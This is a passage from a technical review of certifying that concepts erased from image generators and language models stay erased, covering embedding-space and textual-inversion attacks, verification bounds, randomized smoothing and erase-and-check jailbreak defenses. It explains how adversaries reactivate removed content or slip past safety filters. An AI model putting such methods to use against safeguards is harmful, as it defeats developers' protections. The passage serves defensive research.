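| Up to 1 | 494,071 | 8 minutes |
| Up to 2 | 109,847,818,276 | 3.5 years |
| Up to 3 | about 1.45 × 10¹⁶ | about 460,000 years |

The counts are slightly too high for typed text, because the encoder would split the text of some of these sequences into different tokens. The counts also leave out insertions and deletions.

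An auditor could find R exactly in minutes for one substitution. They could also skip the ball and test each prompt directly, but this takes much longer because each prompt needs many pictures. To claim with 95% confidence that all 494,071 prompts have a leakage probability of at most 1%, the auditor would need about 1,600 pictures from each prompt without a single leak, which would take 25 years at one picture per second. Single-character changes are far easier to cover because a 40-character prompt has at most 7,695 of them, using the 95 characters on a standard English keyboard.

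For two or more substitutions, R needs a calculation rather than a list. The text encoder first looks up a fixed vector for each token, before it processes them together. If the certificate places its ball around these vectors and covers the encoder as well as the denoiser, the calculation is short. Let D be the largest distance between the vectors of any two tokens in the vocabulary. Replacing *k* tokens moves the whole list by at most

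R ≤ √k × D

This radius is safe, but it covers far more than written prompts. Even a ball of radius D lets the adversary turn any one token into any other, stop anywhere in between, or shift all ten tokens at once by D/√10 each. Nobody can type most of these inputs, but a proof for the ball has to rule out leaks at all of them, so it can fail even when no written prompt within *k* substitutions leaks. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the model edited with UCE leaked more than twice as often when the attacker could set the embedding as it did under an attack on the prompt, which suggests how much this matters.

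Allowing only near-synonym substitutions would make D smaller, but the certificate would then not cover an attacker who substitutes words with different meanings. Methods that work directly on tokens avoid using an overly large ball in embedding space.

Neither threat model covers complete rewordings well. "A painting in the style of Van Gogh" and "swirling stars over a village, by the Dutchman who cut off his ear" share almost no tokens, and their embeddings may not be close. To cover every rewording, *k* would have to be about the length of the prompt, and the set would then contain every prompt of that length.

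### Inputs that carry the content themselves

The problem with certifying every possible input is that an adversary with an unlimited embedding can supply the content as well as ask for it.

In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) showed how much text one input vector can hold. They froze the weights of several language models. For each text, they placed one extra vector in front of it and adjusted that vector until the model predicted the text correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single vector was enough for 1,568 tokens, or more than a thousand words. The model predicted over 99% of the tokens correctly when given the correct text before each one.

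The result was the same for fan fiction that appeared online after the model's release, so it did not depend on the model having memorised the texts during training. One vector could also hold 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The information about which words to produce must have come from the vector. Neither a removal method nor retraining from scratch could have prevented this, because the model had never contained the fan fiction or the random sequences.

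Kuratov and colleagues also give an upper limit on what a vector can hold:

tokens ≤ (numbers in the vector × bits per number) / log₂(vocabulary size)

An embedding in Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, so with a vocabulary of 128,256 it can encode at most 1,931 tokens in theory. In practice the model reached 512.

The same arithmetic applies to an image generator. At 16 bits per number, SDXL's full embedding takes up about 315 kilobytes, as much as many photographs. A written prompt can have up to 75 tokens, each carrying at most log₂(49,408) = 15.6 bits, so it carries at most 146 bytes. An adversary who sets the embedding directly can therefore supply about 2,000 times as much data as one who writes a prompt, though the denoiser can probably use only part of what an embedding could hold.

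Textual inversion was designed to teach image generators new concepts, such as a user's own cat. It takes a few example pictures and searches for an embedding of an invented word that makes the model produce similar ones, while keeping the model's weights frozen. The same procedure becomes an attack when it is applied to an edited model with pictures of the removed concept. If the attack succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the edit left the concept in place or the pictures taught it again. Running the search on a model that never saw the concept would help distinguish these cases. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (2026) proposes measuring how much effort it takes to steer the frozen model back to the concept. This treats reactivation as a matter of degree, but the measured effort is not a bound on leakage.

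An attacker who can choose any embedding cannot defeat every model, since a model that ignored its input would be safe, though useless. Among models that do use their input, the evidence that such attacks succeed is stronger for language models than for image generators. The image generator that Lu and colleagues edited by gradient ascent hardly ever leaked even when the attacker could set the embedding, but that may be partly because the edit also damaged its ability to draw other things.

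Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, describe how a user can also put removed knowledge back into a language model by including it in a written prompt, so that the model can act as if it had never forgotten. They conclude that even exact unlearning is not enough to control what a model produces, and that developers will also need to filter content.

The simplest case is a prompt that contains a forbidden text and asks the model to repeat it. Any capable model will do so nearly every time, so a per-prompt bound over all possible prompts would have to be close to 1. This leak is fairly harmless, since the user already had the text. A more serious leak occurs if the model can, for instance, work out a missing step in a hazardous procedure from a textbook chapter the user pasted in. An image generator with a limit of 75 tokens has no room for a chapter, but a user can still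 describe a face or a style.

A certificate therefore has to either limit what the adversary supplies or bound only what the model adds to it, for example by comparing the model with one that never saw the content. In the discrete threat model, an adversary who can substitute up to three tokens in a 10-token prompt has 1.45 × 10¹⁶ prompts to choose from. That choice conveys at most 54 bits, which is enough to name a painter but not to include the text of a manual.

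A radius alone does not set a comparable limit. Even if each of the 157,696 numbers in SDXL's embedding could take only two values inside the ball, the adversary could still encode about 20 kilobytes of information in it. To rule out content smuggled in this way, the certificate needs a proof that the model's output cannot change much over such small distances.

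## Bounding the network's output by calculation

Deterministic verification is one way to prove that the output cannot change much. It calculates from the model's weights how far the output can move for any embedding in a ball, and it needs no confidence level because it uses no random sampling.

The three main methods are interval bound propagation, linear relaxation and Lipschitz constants. All three are sound, meaning they never approve a false claim, but they often fail to prove a true one. Complete methods avoid such failures by splitting the region into smaller pieces until they find a proof or a counterexample. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) points out that the problem is NP-complete even for simple networks, so the known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case.

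Each of these methods can be applied to an edited image generator once the starting noise is fixed. The generator and the detector then form a single function s(x), which turns an embedding *x* into a detector score. If a calculation proves that s(x) stays below the detector's threshold throughout the ball, no embedding in the ball can produce a flagged picture from that noise.

### Three calculations on a small network

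Consider a network with two inputs and one output:

h₁ = relu(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = relu(x₁ − x₂), y = h₁ − h₂

The ReLU function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the input is (1, 0) and an adversary may change each number by up to 0.1.

Interval bound propagation replaces every number with a range and pushes the ranges through the network. For a layer that computes Wx + b from inputs between *l* and *u*, the new ends of the range are

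l′ = W⁺l + W⁻u + b, u′ = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

where W⁺ contains only the positive weights and W⁻ only the negative ones. In the example, h₁ and h₂ both lie between 0.8 and 1.2, so the method puts *y* between 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4.

The true range is half as wide. Both sums are positive, so relu changes nothing and y = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval method gave a wider range because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, even though both depend on x₁ and x₂. It allowed h₁ to be 1.2 while h₂ was 0.8, but h₁ reaches 1.2 only when x₁ = 1.1 and x₂ = 0.1, and then h₂ is 1.

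Linear relaxation keeps such links by expressing its bounds in terms of the original input. The best-known version is CROWN. Where the input *v* of a relu may be negative or positive, somewhere between *l* and *u*, CROWN encloses the relu between two straight lines:

λv ≤ relu(v) ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l), with λ between 0 and 1

CROWN then works backwards from the output and combines these lines into two linear functions of the input, one below the network's output and one above it. In the example neither relu can switch, so CROWN finds y = 2x₂ and the exact range. It loses precision when a relu can switch. If *v* lies between −1 and 1, the upper line is (v + 1)/2, which allows a value of 0.5 at v = 0, where the true value is 0. A refinement called α-CROWN searches for the values of λ that give the tightest bounds.

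A Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the output can change:

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

The auditor's limit of 0.2 per unit of distance was a Lipschitz constant. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid Lipschitz constant, L, for the whole network. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector, and for relu it is 1. Both linear layers in the example have a constant of √2, so L = 2. The corners of the allowed square are 0.141 from its centre, where *y* is 0, so *y* lies between −0.28 and 0.28. For a generator with a detector attached, the corresponding bound is s(x) ≤ s(x₀) + L · r.

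### How the error grows

Doubling an interval's width once may be tolerable, but if each of 12 layers did so, the final interval would be 2¹² = 4,096 times too wide. A true range of ±0.2 would come out as about ±819, which is useless as a bound on a detector score that always lies between 0 and 1.

A denoiser makes this much worse because it runs repeatedly on its own output. If the denoiser consisted of those 12 layers, 50 steps would double the error 600 times, multiplying it by about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. Even if each step only doubled the error, 50 steps would multiply it by about 10¹⁵.

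The bounds can loosen quickly as layers are added, depending on the weights. To save memory, Vorobyov and Ilyushin split a CROWN calculation between two graphics processors and used intervals for some of the intermediate layers. On a digit classifier with two layers of 256 units, the bounds hardly changed. With four layers they were up to 5.6 looser than those from ordinary CROWN, and with six layers up to 792 looser.

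*Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives an example of the same problem over repeated steps. It studies models that read text one token at a time and update an internal state, which resembles a denoiser updating a picture. Each step of the example rotates a pair of numbers by 45 degrees, shrinks it by 15% and adds an input of at most ε. The true state never gets further than 4.7ε from zero, but the calculated interval for each number reaches ±2.5ε(1.2ᵗ − 1) after *t* steps, or about ±22,700ε after 50. The interval grows because each rotated box has to be enclosed in a larger upright box, and the enlargement compounds.

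Bounding the same state with a disk removes the growth, because a rotated disk still fits in a disk of the same size. The growth therefore comes from the bounding method and is not evidence that the model is unstable. But a denoiser is far more complicated than a rotation, so a suitable shape is much harder to find.

Lipschitz constants also compound. Suppose that one denoising step stretches any existing difference between two unfinished pictures by at most a factor *a*, and that a distance *r* between their embeddings adds at most b · r. After T steps from the same noise, the pictures differ by at most

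b · r · (aᵀ − 1)/(a − 1)

With b = 1 and T = 50, this is about 10r if a = 0.9 but 45,500r if a = 1.2. A useful bound for the whole run therefore requires a proof that most steps shrink differences or increase them only slightly.

### From the prompt to the detector

The text encoder is a transformer, a type of network built around attention, in which each token's vector is updated with information from the others. A certificate whose ball surrounds the encoder's output can leave the encoder out, but it cannot avoid attention, because Stable Diffusion's denoiser uses attention to read the embedding. An attention layer computes

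softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

In the text encoder, each attention layer computes Q, K and V from its input, using a separate matrix for each. The softmax turns the scores in QKᵀ into positive weights that add up to 1. The layer therefore multiplies parts of its input by one another, which causes problems for all three methods.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that attention has no Lipschitz constant over all inputs. The function x² has none either, because its slope grows without limit as *x* does. Attention has a constant within a bounded ball of inputs, but someone has to calculate it for that ball, and it may be very large.

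Linear relaxation has to enclose each product between two planes. For numbers *q* and *k* with known lower and upper limits, a standard upper plane is

qk ≤ k_U · q + q_L · k − q_L · k_U

If q and k both lie between −1 and 1, their product satisfies qk ≤ q − k + 1. The right-hand side describes a plane, which is a loose bound at q = k = 0, where the product is 0 but the plane's value is 1. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) search for the best mixture of this plane and its mirror image, k − q + 1. They proved that a review's sentiment label stays the same when the embedding of one word moves by a limited amount, for models of up to six layers and for TinyBERT, a compact language model. On six-layer transformers, they sometimes certified changes 3.6 times as large as an earlier method could.

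Even one more layer of attention can make these methods fail. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested them on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 124 million weights. They allowed every number in the embedding to change by up to 0.001 and tried to prove that the token receiving the most attention stays the same. The table shows how often each method succeeded. The last row shows how often an attack failed to find a counterexample, which is an upper limit on how often any proof could succeed.

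| Method | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | 43.5% | 0.2% |
| Intervals | 52.3% | 26.9% |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| No counterexample found | 72.7% | 78.1% |

The paper's method does better because it keeps the products in QKᵀ as polynomials instead of approximating them with planes. CROWN is usually tighter than intervals, but it does worse here because its bounds on the softmax become extremely wide when it works backwards through the layer.

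The sampler also runs the denoiser repeatedly, and at every step guidance combines two of the denoiser's predictions. An interval calculation that treats the two as unrelated widens their ranges by a factor of up to 2α − 1, where α is the guidance scale. At the common setting of α = 7.5, the factor is up to 14, although the sampler then uses only part of the combined prediction.

The random start is a different kind of obstacle. A certificate is supposed to bound the leakage probability, but a calculation for one fixed start covers only that start. Treating the noise as another input with a range does not help much. Stable Diffusion 1.5 normally begins with 16,384 random numbers, and each would need a range of about ±5 for all of them to fall within range 99% of the time. These ranges also include starts that would practically never occur by chance, and the proof would have to rule out the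 concept for those too. For many models, some start within these ranges probably does produce the concept, since Lu and colleagues could often bring a concept back by manipulating the unfinished picture.

The auditor could do better by drawing 300 starts at random and trying to prove, for each, that no embedding in the ball produces a flagged picture. If all 300 proofs succeeded, the auditor could state with 95% confidence that at least 99% of starts are safe throughout the ball. The leakage probability, as judged by the detector, would then be at most 1% at every embedding in the ball. This conclusion is much stronger than 300 pictures could support, but it requires 300 proofs about the whole computation from embedding to score.

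Language models are easier in this respect, because their randomness consists of choices among a finite number of tokens. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the leakage probability for one fixed prompt. Its program builds a tree of possible answers, always working on the most probable unresolved branch. If the answer on that branch is complete, a detector checks it. Otherwise, the model supplies the probabilities of the next token. Suppose the answers found to be harmless add up to 93% of the probability and the harmful ones to 2%. The other 5% is unresolved, so the leakage probability is between 2% and 7%.

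These bounds need no confidence level. The team was able to calculate them for models with 4 to 70 billion weights because the program runs the model as usual and never has to bound its layers. But the bounds cover only the prompt that was run, not a region around it. Long answers are also difficult. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at every position, the most likely 100-token answer has a probability of only 0.003%, so a great many answers may remain unresolved.

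The last step again uses a detector to stand in for the concept, because nobody has a formula for "contains a Van Gogh". Wadhwa and colleagues also note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification. An image detector is usually another neural network, and the bounds on its output are also loose. The range of pictures passed to it includes meaningless mixtures that the generator would never produce. If the detector would flag even one of these, the proof fails, although the edited model may be safe.

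### The largest networks verified

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium appear to be the largest transformers anyone had applied such bounds to by late 2026. For GPT-2 small, Zhang and colleagues checked whether the most likely next token stays the same when every number in the embedding changes by up to 0.002. They certified this for 45 of 50 texts when comparing the token with the most likely alternatives, and for 20 of 50 when comparing it with the entire vocabulary.

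These results are not full proofs. Beyond the first layer, the method replaces the network with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error, which the team estimated from samples and doubled for safety. They also have a proven version, but it is far looser. Attacks found no counterexample in 450 checks of GPT-2 small and a small BERT model.

For GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights, the property concerned only the second layer. The team certified that the most-attended token stays the same in 41% of cases, for changes of up to 0.0005. Each text took about 45 minutes.

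The regions were also tiny. According to Zhang and colleagues, a change of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so the box around a text contains no other written text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes interval methods for word substitutions as difficult to scale to large models. The text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 is about as large as GPT-2 small, but the denoiser has about 860 million weights and runs twice at each of about 50 steps.

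Networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant can be much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built image classifiers with up to 2 billion weights and a Lipschitz constant of 1. Most of the calculation is multiplication by matrices that rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it, and the networks don't use attention. They proved that a picture's label stays the same under any change to the picture up to a given straight-line distance.

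On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the biggest model gave the correct label and a proof for 22.4% of test pictures at a distance of 1. A second model, trained for a distance of 0.14, did so for 41.2%. Without any attack, the two models labelled 41% and 57% of pictures correctly. Ordinary classifiers label more than 85% correctly.

Developers cannot add this property to an existing generator, because the limits have to hold during training. Tight limits have also greatly reduced the accuracy of transformers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes a language model with 145 million weights and a Lipschitz constant below 10, which predicted 21% of tokens correctly. To match the 39.4% of an ordinary model, the upper bound on the constant had to rise to 10²⁶⁴. The true constant may be far smaller, but a certificate can rely only on the proven bound.

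### Diffusion models used as classifiers

The closest thing to a Lipschitz certificate for an image generator concerns a different use of the same kind of model. Chen, Dong and colleagues, in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, use a diffusion model (a generator that works by removing noise) to label pictures. They add noise to a picture x₀ and ask the denoiser to restore it, once for each possible label *y*. The label that gives the smallest average error wins:

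error(y) = Σ wₜ · E‖Φ(xₜ, y) − x₀‖², summed over noise levels *t*

Here xₜ is the noisy picture, Φ(xₜ, y) is the denoiser's restoration, wₜ is a fixed weight and E is the average over the random noise.

The proof uses the average over noisy copies of the picture. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of these copies slightly, but the old and new distributions still overlap almost completely, so the averages over them must be close. This limits how fast the result can change, and deriving the limit requires no calculation with the denoiser's weights. The limit does not get worse for larger pictures.

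But the certified distances are small. The theorem can never certify more than 0.39, and the average was 0.156. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, so a distance of 0.156 is equivalent to changing each number by less than one brightness level out of 255. The team got better results by adding a second layer of noise and taking a vote, which certified 82.2% of CIFAR-10 test pictures at a distance of 0.25 and 54.5% at 0.75.

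None of this carries over directly to concept removal. The theorem covers an adversary who changes the picture while the labels stay fixed, but an adversary who wants a concept back changes the embedding, which serves as the label. Differences can also build up in a generator because it feeds each result into the next step, whereas the classifier uses each restoration separately and averages the errors.

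The leakage probability is also an average, but only over the starting noise. Moving the embedding does not shift that noise, so the argument about overlapping noise clouds does not apply, and the leakage probability can still jump from 0 to 1 over a very short distance. The argument would apply to a prompt only if the model also added random noise to the embedding.

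## Smoothing the model with random noise on the embedding

Adding that noise takes one line of code. Each time someone requests a picture, the program adds a random number to every number in the embedding before passing the result to the denoiser. The leakage probability can then change only gradually as the embedding changes, however large or complicated the network is, and a developer can prove a limit on that rate of change without any calculation on the weights.

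### The smoothing theorem

Researchers call this technique randomized smoothing and first used it on image classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a smoothed classifier out of any ordinary one. It makes many copies of a picture, adds Gaussian noise to each (random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ), runs the ordinary classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. If that label has a probability *p* above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same under any change to the picture shorter than

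R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below *z*, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With p = 0.99, R is 2.33σ.

The proof again relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of the original picture and those of the altered one. The only fact it uses about the classifier is how often it returns each label, so the classifier can have any number of layers, use attention and even behave randomly. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues correctly labelled and certified 37% of test pictures at a distance of 1. Seven years later, the largest network that Hu, Hu and Fredrikson designed for calculated bounds reached 22.4%. Calculated bounds are certain, though, while each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

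### From labels to leaks

For concept removal, let *g* be the chance that the detector finds the concept in a picture made from a noisy copy of the embedding *x*:

g(x) = Pr[D(f(x + η, ξ)) = 1], with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here η is the noise on the embedding and ξ, as before, is everything else random in the run. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) points out that the theorem covers any function whose output is 0 or 1, including a detector's verdict.

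Suppose an attacker moves the embedding from *x* to *x′*, a distance *r* away, so that the noise is now centered on *x′*. The auditor knows only *g(x)*, so she has to assume that the embeddings that leak are wherever they help the attacker most. The further a point lies in the direction of the move, the more likely the noise around *x′* is to reach it, compared with the noise around *x*. In the worst case, therefore, every embedding beyond some flat boundary perpendicular to the move always leaks, and no embedding before the boundary ever does.

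Along any one direction, the noise is a normal number with standard deviation σ. For a share g(x) of the old cloud to lie beyond the boundary, the boundary must be −σΦ⁻¹(g(x)) away from *x*. The new cloud's centre is closer by *r*, so the share of the new cloud beyond the boundary gives the bound:

g(x′) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(g(x)) + r/σ)

If g(x) is 0.001, the boundary is 3.09σ away, and an attacker who could move the embedding that far would succeed half the time. No tighter bound is possible from g(x) alone, because a model with exactly this boundary could exist. A real generator probably leaks less than the bound allows.

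To show with 99% confidence that g(x) is at most 0.001, the auditor needs 4,603 pictures with no detections, since 0.999^4,603 is just under 0.01. Each picture needs fresh noise on the embedding and a fresh starting point. At one picture per second, the test takes about 77 minutes. Allowing one detection raises the number of pictures to about 6,600. The table shows the bound that 4,603 pictures without a detection give at different distances, and how many pictures are needed to bring it down to 1%.

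| Distance moved | Bound when g(x) ≤ 0.001 | g(x) needed for a bound of 0.01 | Pictures needed, with no detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ | 0.018 | 0.00044 | about 10,500 |
| 2σ | 0.138 | 0.0000076 | about 607,000 |
| 3σ | 0.46 | 0.00000005 | about 92 million |

This guarantee applies to each individual prompt, which random sampling could not provide for the unsmoothed model. An attacker who targets a narrow region of embeddings where the model always leaks the removed content now succeeds only when the noisy embedding lands inside that region.

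Smoothing also makes it easier to correct for the detector's mistakes, because the auditor no longer needs a catch rate for every embedding in the ball. The theorem also holds when a person judges whether the concept appears, so she only needs to know how often a person would find it in pictures generated from noisy copies of *x*. If the detector catches 95% of the leaks in those pictures, the rate rises from 0.001 to 0.00105 after correction, and the bound at a distance of σ rises from 1.8% to 1.9%. If it catches only 16%, the bound rises to 6.7%.

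*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proves a more lenient rule, under which a smoothing certificate remains valid with an imperfect judge if the judge's error rate is below 50%. The proof assumes that the judge is as likely to mistake a harmful answer for a harmless one as the reverse. A detector that misses most instances of a concept but rarely raises false alarms doesn't satisfy this assumption.

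### Deploying the smoothed model

The certificate holds only for the model with the noise switched on, so users must be given that version. Producing a picture takes only one noisy copy of the embedding, because g(x) is the chance of a leak in a single picture made from a single noisy copy. Smoothing therefore adds almost no computation per picture, whereas a smoothed classifier has to process many noisy copies of its input for every answer.

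Like other interventions during generation, the noise suits only models that run on a company's own servers. *DSS* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress concepts during generation, describes an adversary who can submit any prompt, repeat requests and optimise the embedding, but can't change the program on the server. At a leakage probability of 1.8%, such an adversary needs about 55 requests on average to succeed once.

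The noise must also be unpredictable. Many image generators let users choose the seed that determines the starting noise. If the same seed determined η, an attacker could calculate η and subtract it from the embedding in advance.

### What the noise does to the pictures

Adding Gaussian noise of size σ to each of *d* numbers moves them a distance of about σ√d. For the 157,696 numbers in SDXL's embedding, that is about 397σ, hundreds of times the distance over which the certificate gives a useful bound. A model that wasn't trained on embeddings this noisy may well stop following the prompt.

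The nearest evidence comes from *CADS* (Sadat, Buhmann and colleagues, 2023), which added Gaussian noise to Stable Diffusion's text embeddings for a different purpose, to make its pictures more varied. In a test with 1,000 captions and ten pictures per caption, the CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches its caption, was 0.31 with and without the noise. A measure of how many pictures look realistic fell from 0.67 to 0.63, while a measure of variety rose from 0.25 to 0.37. Too much noise damaged the pictures in tests on a model that generates pictures of ImageNet classes.

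However, these results say little about smoothing, because the noise in *CADS* fades. In the Stable Diffusion test, the denoiser received only noise for the first tenth of the run and the clean embedding for the last six tenths. The theorem gives no protection in that case. If the program draws new noise at every step, with size σₜ at step *t*, the term r/σ in the bound becomes

r · √(Σ 1/σₜ²), summed over the steps

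One step with no noise makes this sum infinite and raises the bound to 1. Even at a constant noise level, 50 separate draws give the attacker 50 noisy copies of the same embedding, which has the same effect as making *r* seven times as large. The program should therefore draw the noise once per picture and use the same noisy embedding at every step. Sadat and colleagues did not test this.

Training on noisy inputs would probably help. Cohen and colleagues trained their classifiers this way because noisy pictures hardly overlap with ordinary training pictures. Sadat and colleagues used noisy pose pictures to train a generator that draws people in a given pose. The generator learned to associate the noisy poses with particular images, which defeated their purpose but is what a smoothed model must do.

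Noise could also weaken the removal. Lu and colleagues found that adding more noise than usual at each sampling step brought removed concepts back more often, across 13 concepts and three removal methods. They added noise to the unfinished picture, so their result does not directly apply to noise on the embedding. But the risk is similar, because an edit targets the embedding of one prompt and noise moves the input away from that embedding. The smoothed model could therefore produce the removed content on ordinary prompts more often than the edited model did. The auditor would see this in her estimate of g(x).

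### Keeping prompts apart

The theorem applies to every property of a picture, including those that users want. Suppose the smoothed model draws a cat 95% of the time for the prompt "a cat", and the embedding of "a dog" is σ away from that prompt's embedding. Then "a dog" also produces a cat at least Φ(1.645 − 1), or 74%, of the time. For one prompt to produce a cat at least 95% of the time and another at most 5%, their embeddings must be at least 3.3σ apart.

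This limits σ to about 30% of the distance between the two closest prompts that the model must tell apart with that reliability. With 4,603 clean pictures, the bound is 1.8% at a radius of σ, so the same limit applies to that radius. Accepting a bound of 13.8% doubles the radius, which raises its limit to about 60% of the distance.

The limit is a problem for removal because the model may have to respond differently to prompts that are close together. *DSS* reports that sensitive concepts usually occupy local regions of the embedding space, where neighbouring prompts can have related meanings but differ in the sensitive part. A ball small enough to separate such prompts would probably exclude most free rewordings of "a painting by Van Gogh".

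The auditor would therefore need many centres. Suppose she uses 600 prompts, as many as Mansi and colleagues used to certify each concept. To be 99% confident in all 600 bounds at once, she can divide the 1% chance of error equally among them. The number of clean pictures needed per prompt grows only logarithmically with the number of prompts, so it rises from 4,603 to 10,997. The total is 6.6 million pictures, or 76 days at one per second.

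The 600 balls would still leave gaps, and adding more balls cannot fill them. In SDXL's embedding space, covering just one ball would take at least 2^157,696 balls of half its radius. So the certificate can cover only prompts that somebody thought to include and whatever lies very near them.

### Removing the noise again

A denoiser can remove much of the noise before the rest of the model sees it. The theorem allows this, because the denoiser and the model behind it count as one function. In image classification, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) uses an existing diffusion model for the job, a method known as diffusion denoised smoothing. It works in four steps:

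1. Add Gaussian noise of size σ to the picture.
2. Find the stage *t* at which the diffusion model expects that much noise. If ᾱ is the share of the original signal's variance left at that stage, this means solving σ² = (1 − ᾱ)/ᾱ. Then multiply the noisy picture by √ᾱ.
3. Let the diffusion model estimate all the noise at once and subtract it.
4. Classify the cleaned picture, and take a vote over many repetitions.

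The third step uses a single estimate instead of the usual gradual process. According to *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), errors accumulate over the several steps of that process and leave the result far from the original picture.

*DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds a second, smaller set of noise to each cleaned picture and averages the classifier's answers before the vote. On ImageNet, this raised the share of pictures certified at a distance of 1.5 from 36% to 53%. The extra classifications add little time. For 10,000 noisy copies of one picture, denoising took 553 seconds and classification took 11.

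Both methods remove noise from images, so neither can protect a prompt without being adapted. A developer would need a denoiser for embeddings, trained to recover a real prompt's embedding from a noisy one. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* applies a similar method to text, altering tokens and then repairing them. An embedding denoiser could remove most of the noise, because little of it lies in the directions that distinguish one prompt from another. The limit of 3.3σ would still apply, because it holds for every function of the noisy embedding, including one that starts with a perfect denoiser.

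### Bounding the change in the picture

Center smoothing, Kumar and Goldstein's method, returns a picture instead of a label. It generates a picture from each of many noisy copies of the input. Using some measure of difference between pictures, it then looks for the smallest ball that contains at least half of them and returns the picture at the centre.

We can prove that this picture is stable by finding a radius *R* such that, for every input within distance *r*, the ball of radius *R* around the picture contains more than half of the pictures from that input. The smoothing theorem shows how large *R* must be. After an attacker moves the input by at most *r*, the smallest ball containing at least half of the new pictures has a radius of at most *R*. Since the first ball contains more than half of the new pictures and the second contains at least half, they must share a picture, so their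 centres are at most 2*R* apart.

Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on BigGAN, an image generator that takes 128 numbers as input. They certified its outputs against input changes of length 0.01 to 0.05, using 2,000 pictures to choose each output and 10,000 to certify it, which took about three minutes. The practical algorithm and the measure of visual difference loosened the guarantee from 2R to 10R.

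Using this method on a text-to-image model would require fixing the starting noise, because different starting noise produces such different pictures that no small ball could contain half of them. Even with the noise fixed, the guarantee would limit how much the picture changes, not what it shows. It could rule out a leak only if every picture containing the concept differed from the returned one by more than the certified amount, which nobody has proved for an art style or a face.

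### Certificates published so far

No published work appears to have certified an edited image generator by smoothing its embeddings. Mansi and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that nobody had applied randomized smoothing to text-to-image generation. Their certificate adds no noise to the model that people use. *Cert-LAS* (2026) smooths the weights of text-to-image models to protect ownership watermarks. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) smooths a safety filter, rather than a generator, against simultaneous changes to text and images.

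Seferis and colleagues ran the closest test. They used LLaVA 1.6, a language model that also accepts pictures, and an attack that alters a picture to make the model comply with a harmful request. They added noise to the picture, left the text alone and had a second language model judge whether each answer was harmful. With 100 noisy copies, certification took 2.8 seconds on four graphics processors and gave about half the radius of certification with 10,000. They suggest that adding noise to the embedding could extend the method to text, but they did not try it.

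The certificate guarantees that most answers stay harmless, which is much easier to prove than a low probability of leakage. If all 100 answers are harmless, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence up to a distance of 1.5σ, but at that distance the model could still give a harmful answer almost half the time.

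## Guarantees for edits to the written prompt

Adding noise to a prompt's embedding gives a guarantee only within a small distance of that embedding, and changing one word of the prompt can move the embedding farther than that. Other certificates cover a certain number of changes to the text, such as tokens added or words replaced. Researchers developed most of them to protect language models from jailbreaks, which are prompts altered to make a model answer a request it would normally refuse. None of the tests below used a model with a concept removed, but a developer could use some of the methods to guard against prompts that bring a removed concept back.

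### Erasing tokens and checking what remains

Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, introduced a method called erase-and-check. It relies on a safety filter, a classifier that reads a prompt and decides whether the request is harmful. The simplest version deals with text added at the end of a prompt:

1. Run the filter on the prompt as received.
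2. Erase the last token and run the filter on what remains. Repeat until *d* tokens are gone.
3. Block the prompt if the filter flagged any of these strings. Otherwise, pass the original prompt to the model.

Suppose that the filter flags the prompt P, and an attacker adds some text *a* of at most *d* tokens after it. Once the procedure has erased as many tokens as *a* contains, exactly P remains. The filter flags P, so the procedure blocks the whole prompt. The argument uses nothing about *a* except its length, so it holds even against an attacker who knows the filter's weights. For a filter whose verdicts are partly random, it becomes

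Pr[P + *a* is blocked] ≥ Pr[the filter flags P], for every *a* of at most *d* tokens

An auditor can measure the certified accuracy, the share of harmful prompts that the procedure is guaranteed to block, by running the filter on the unaltered prompts. She doesn't have to test any attacks, and the result is the same for every *d*.

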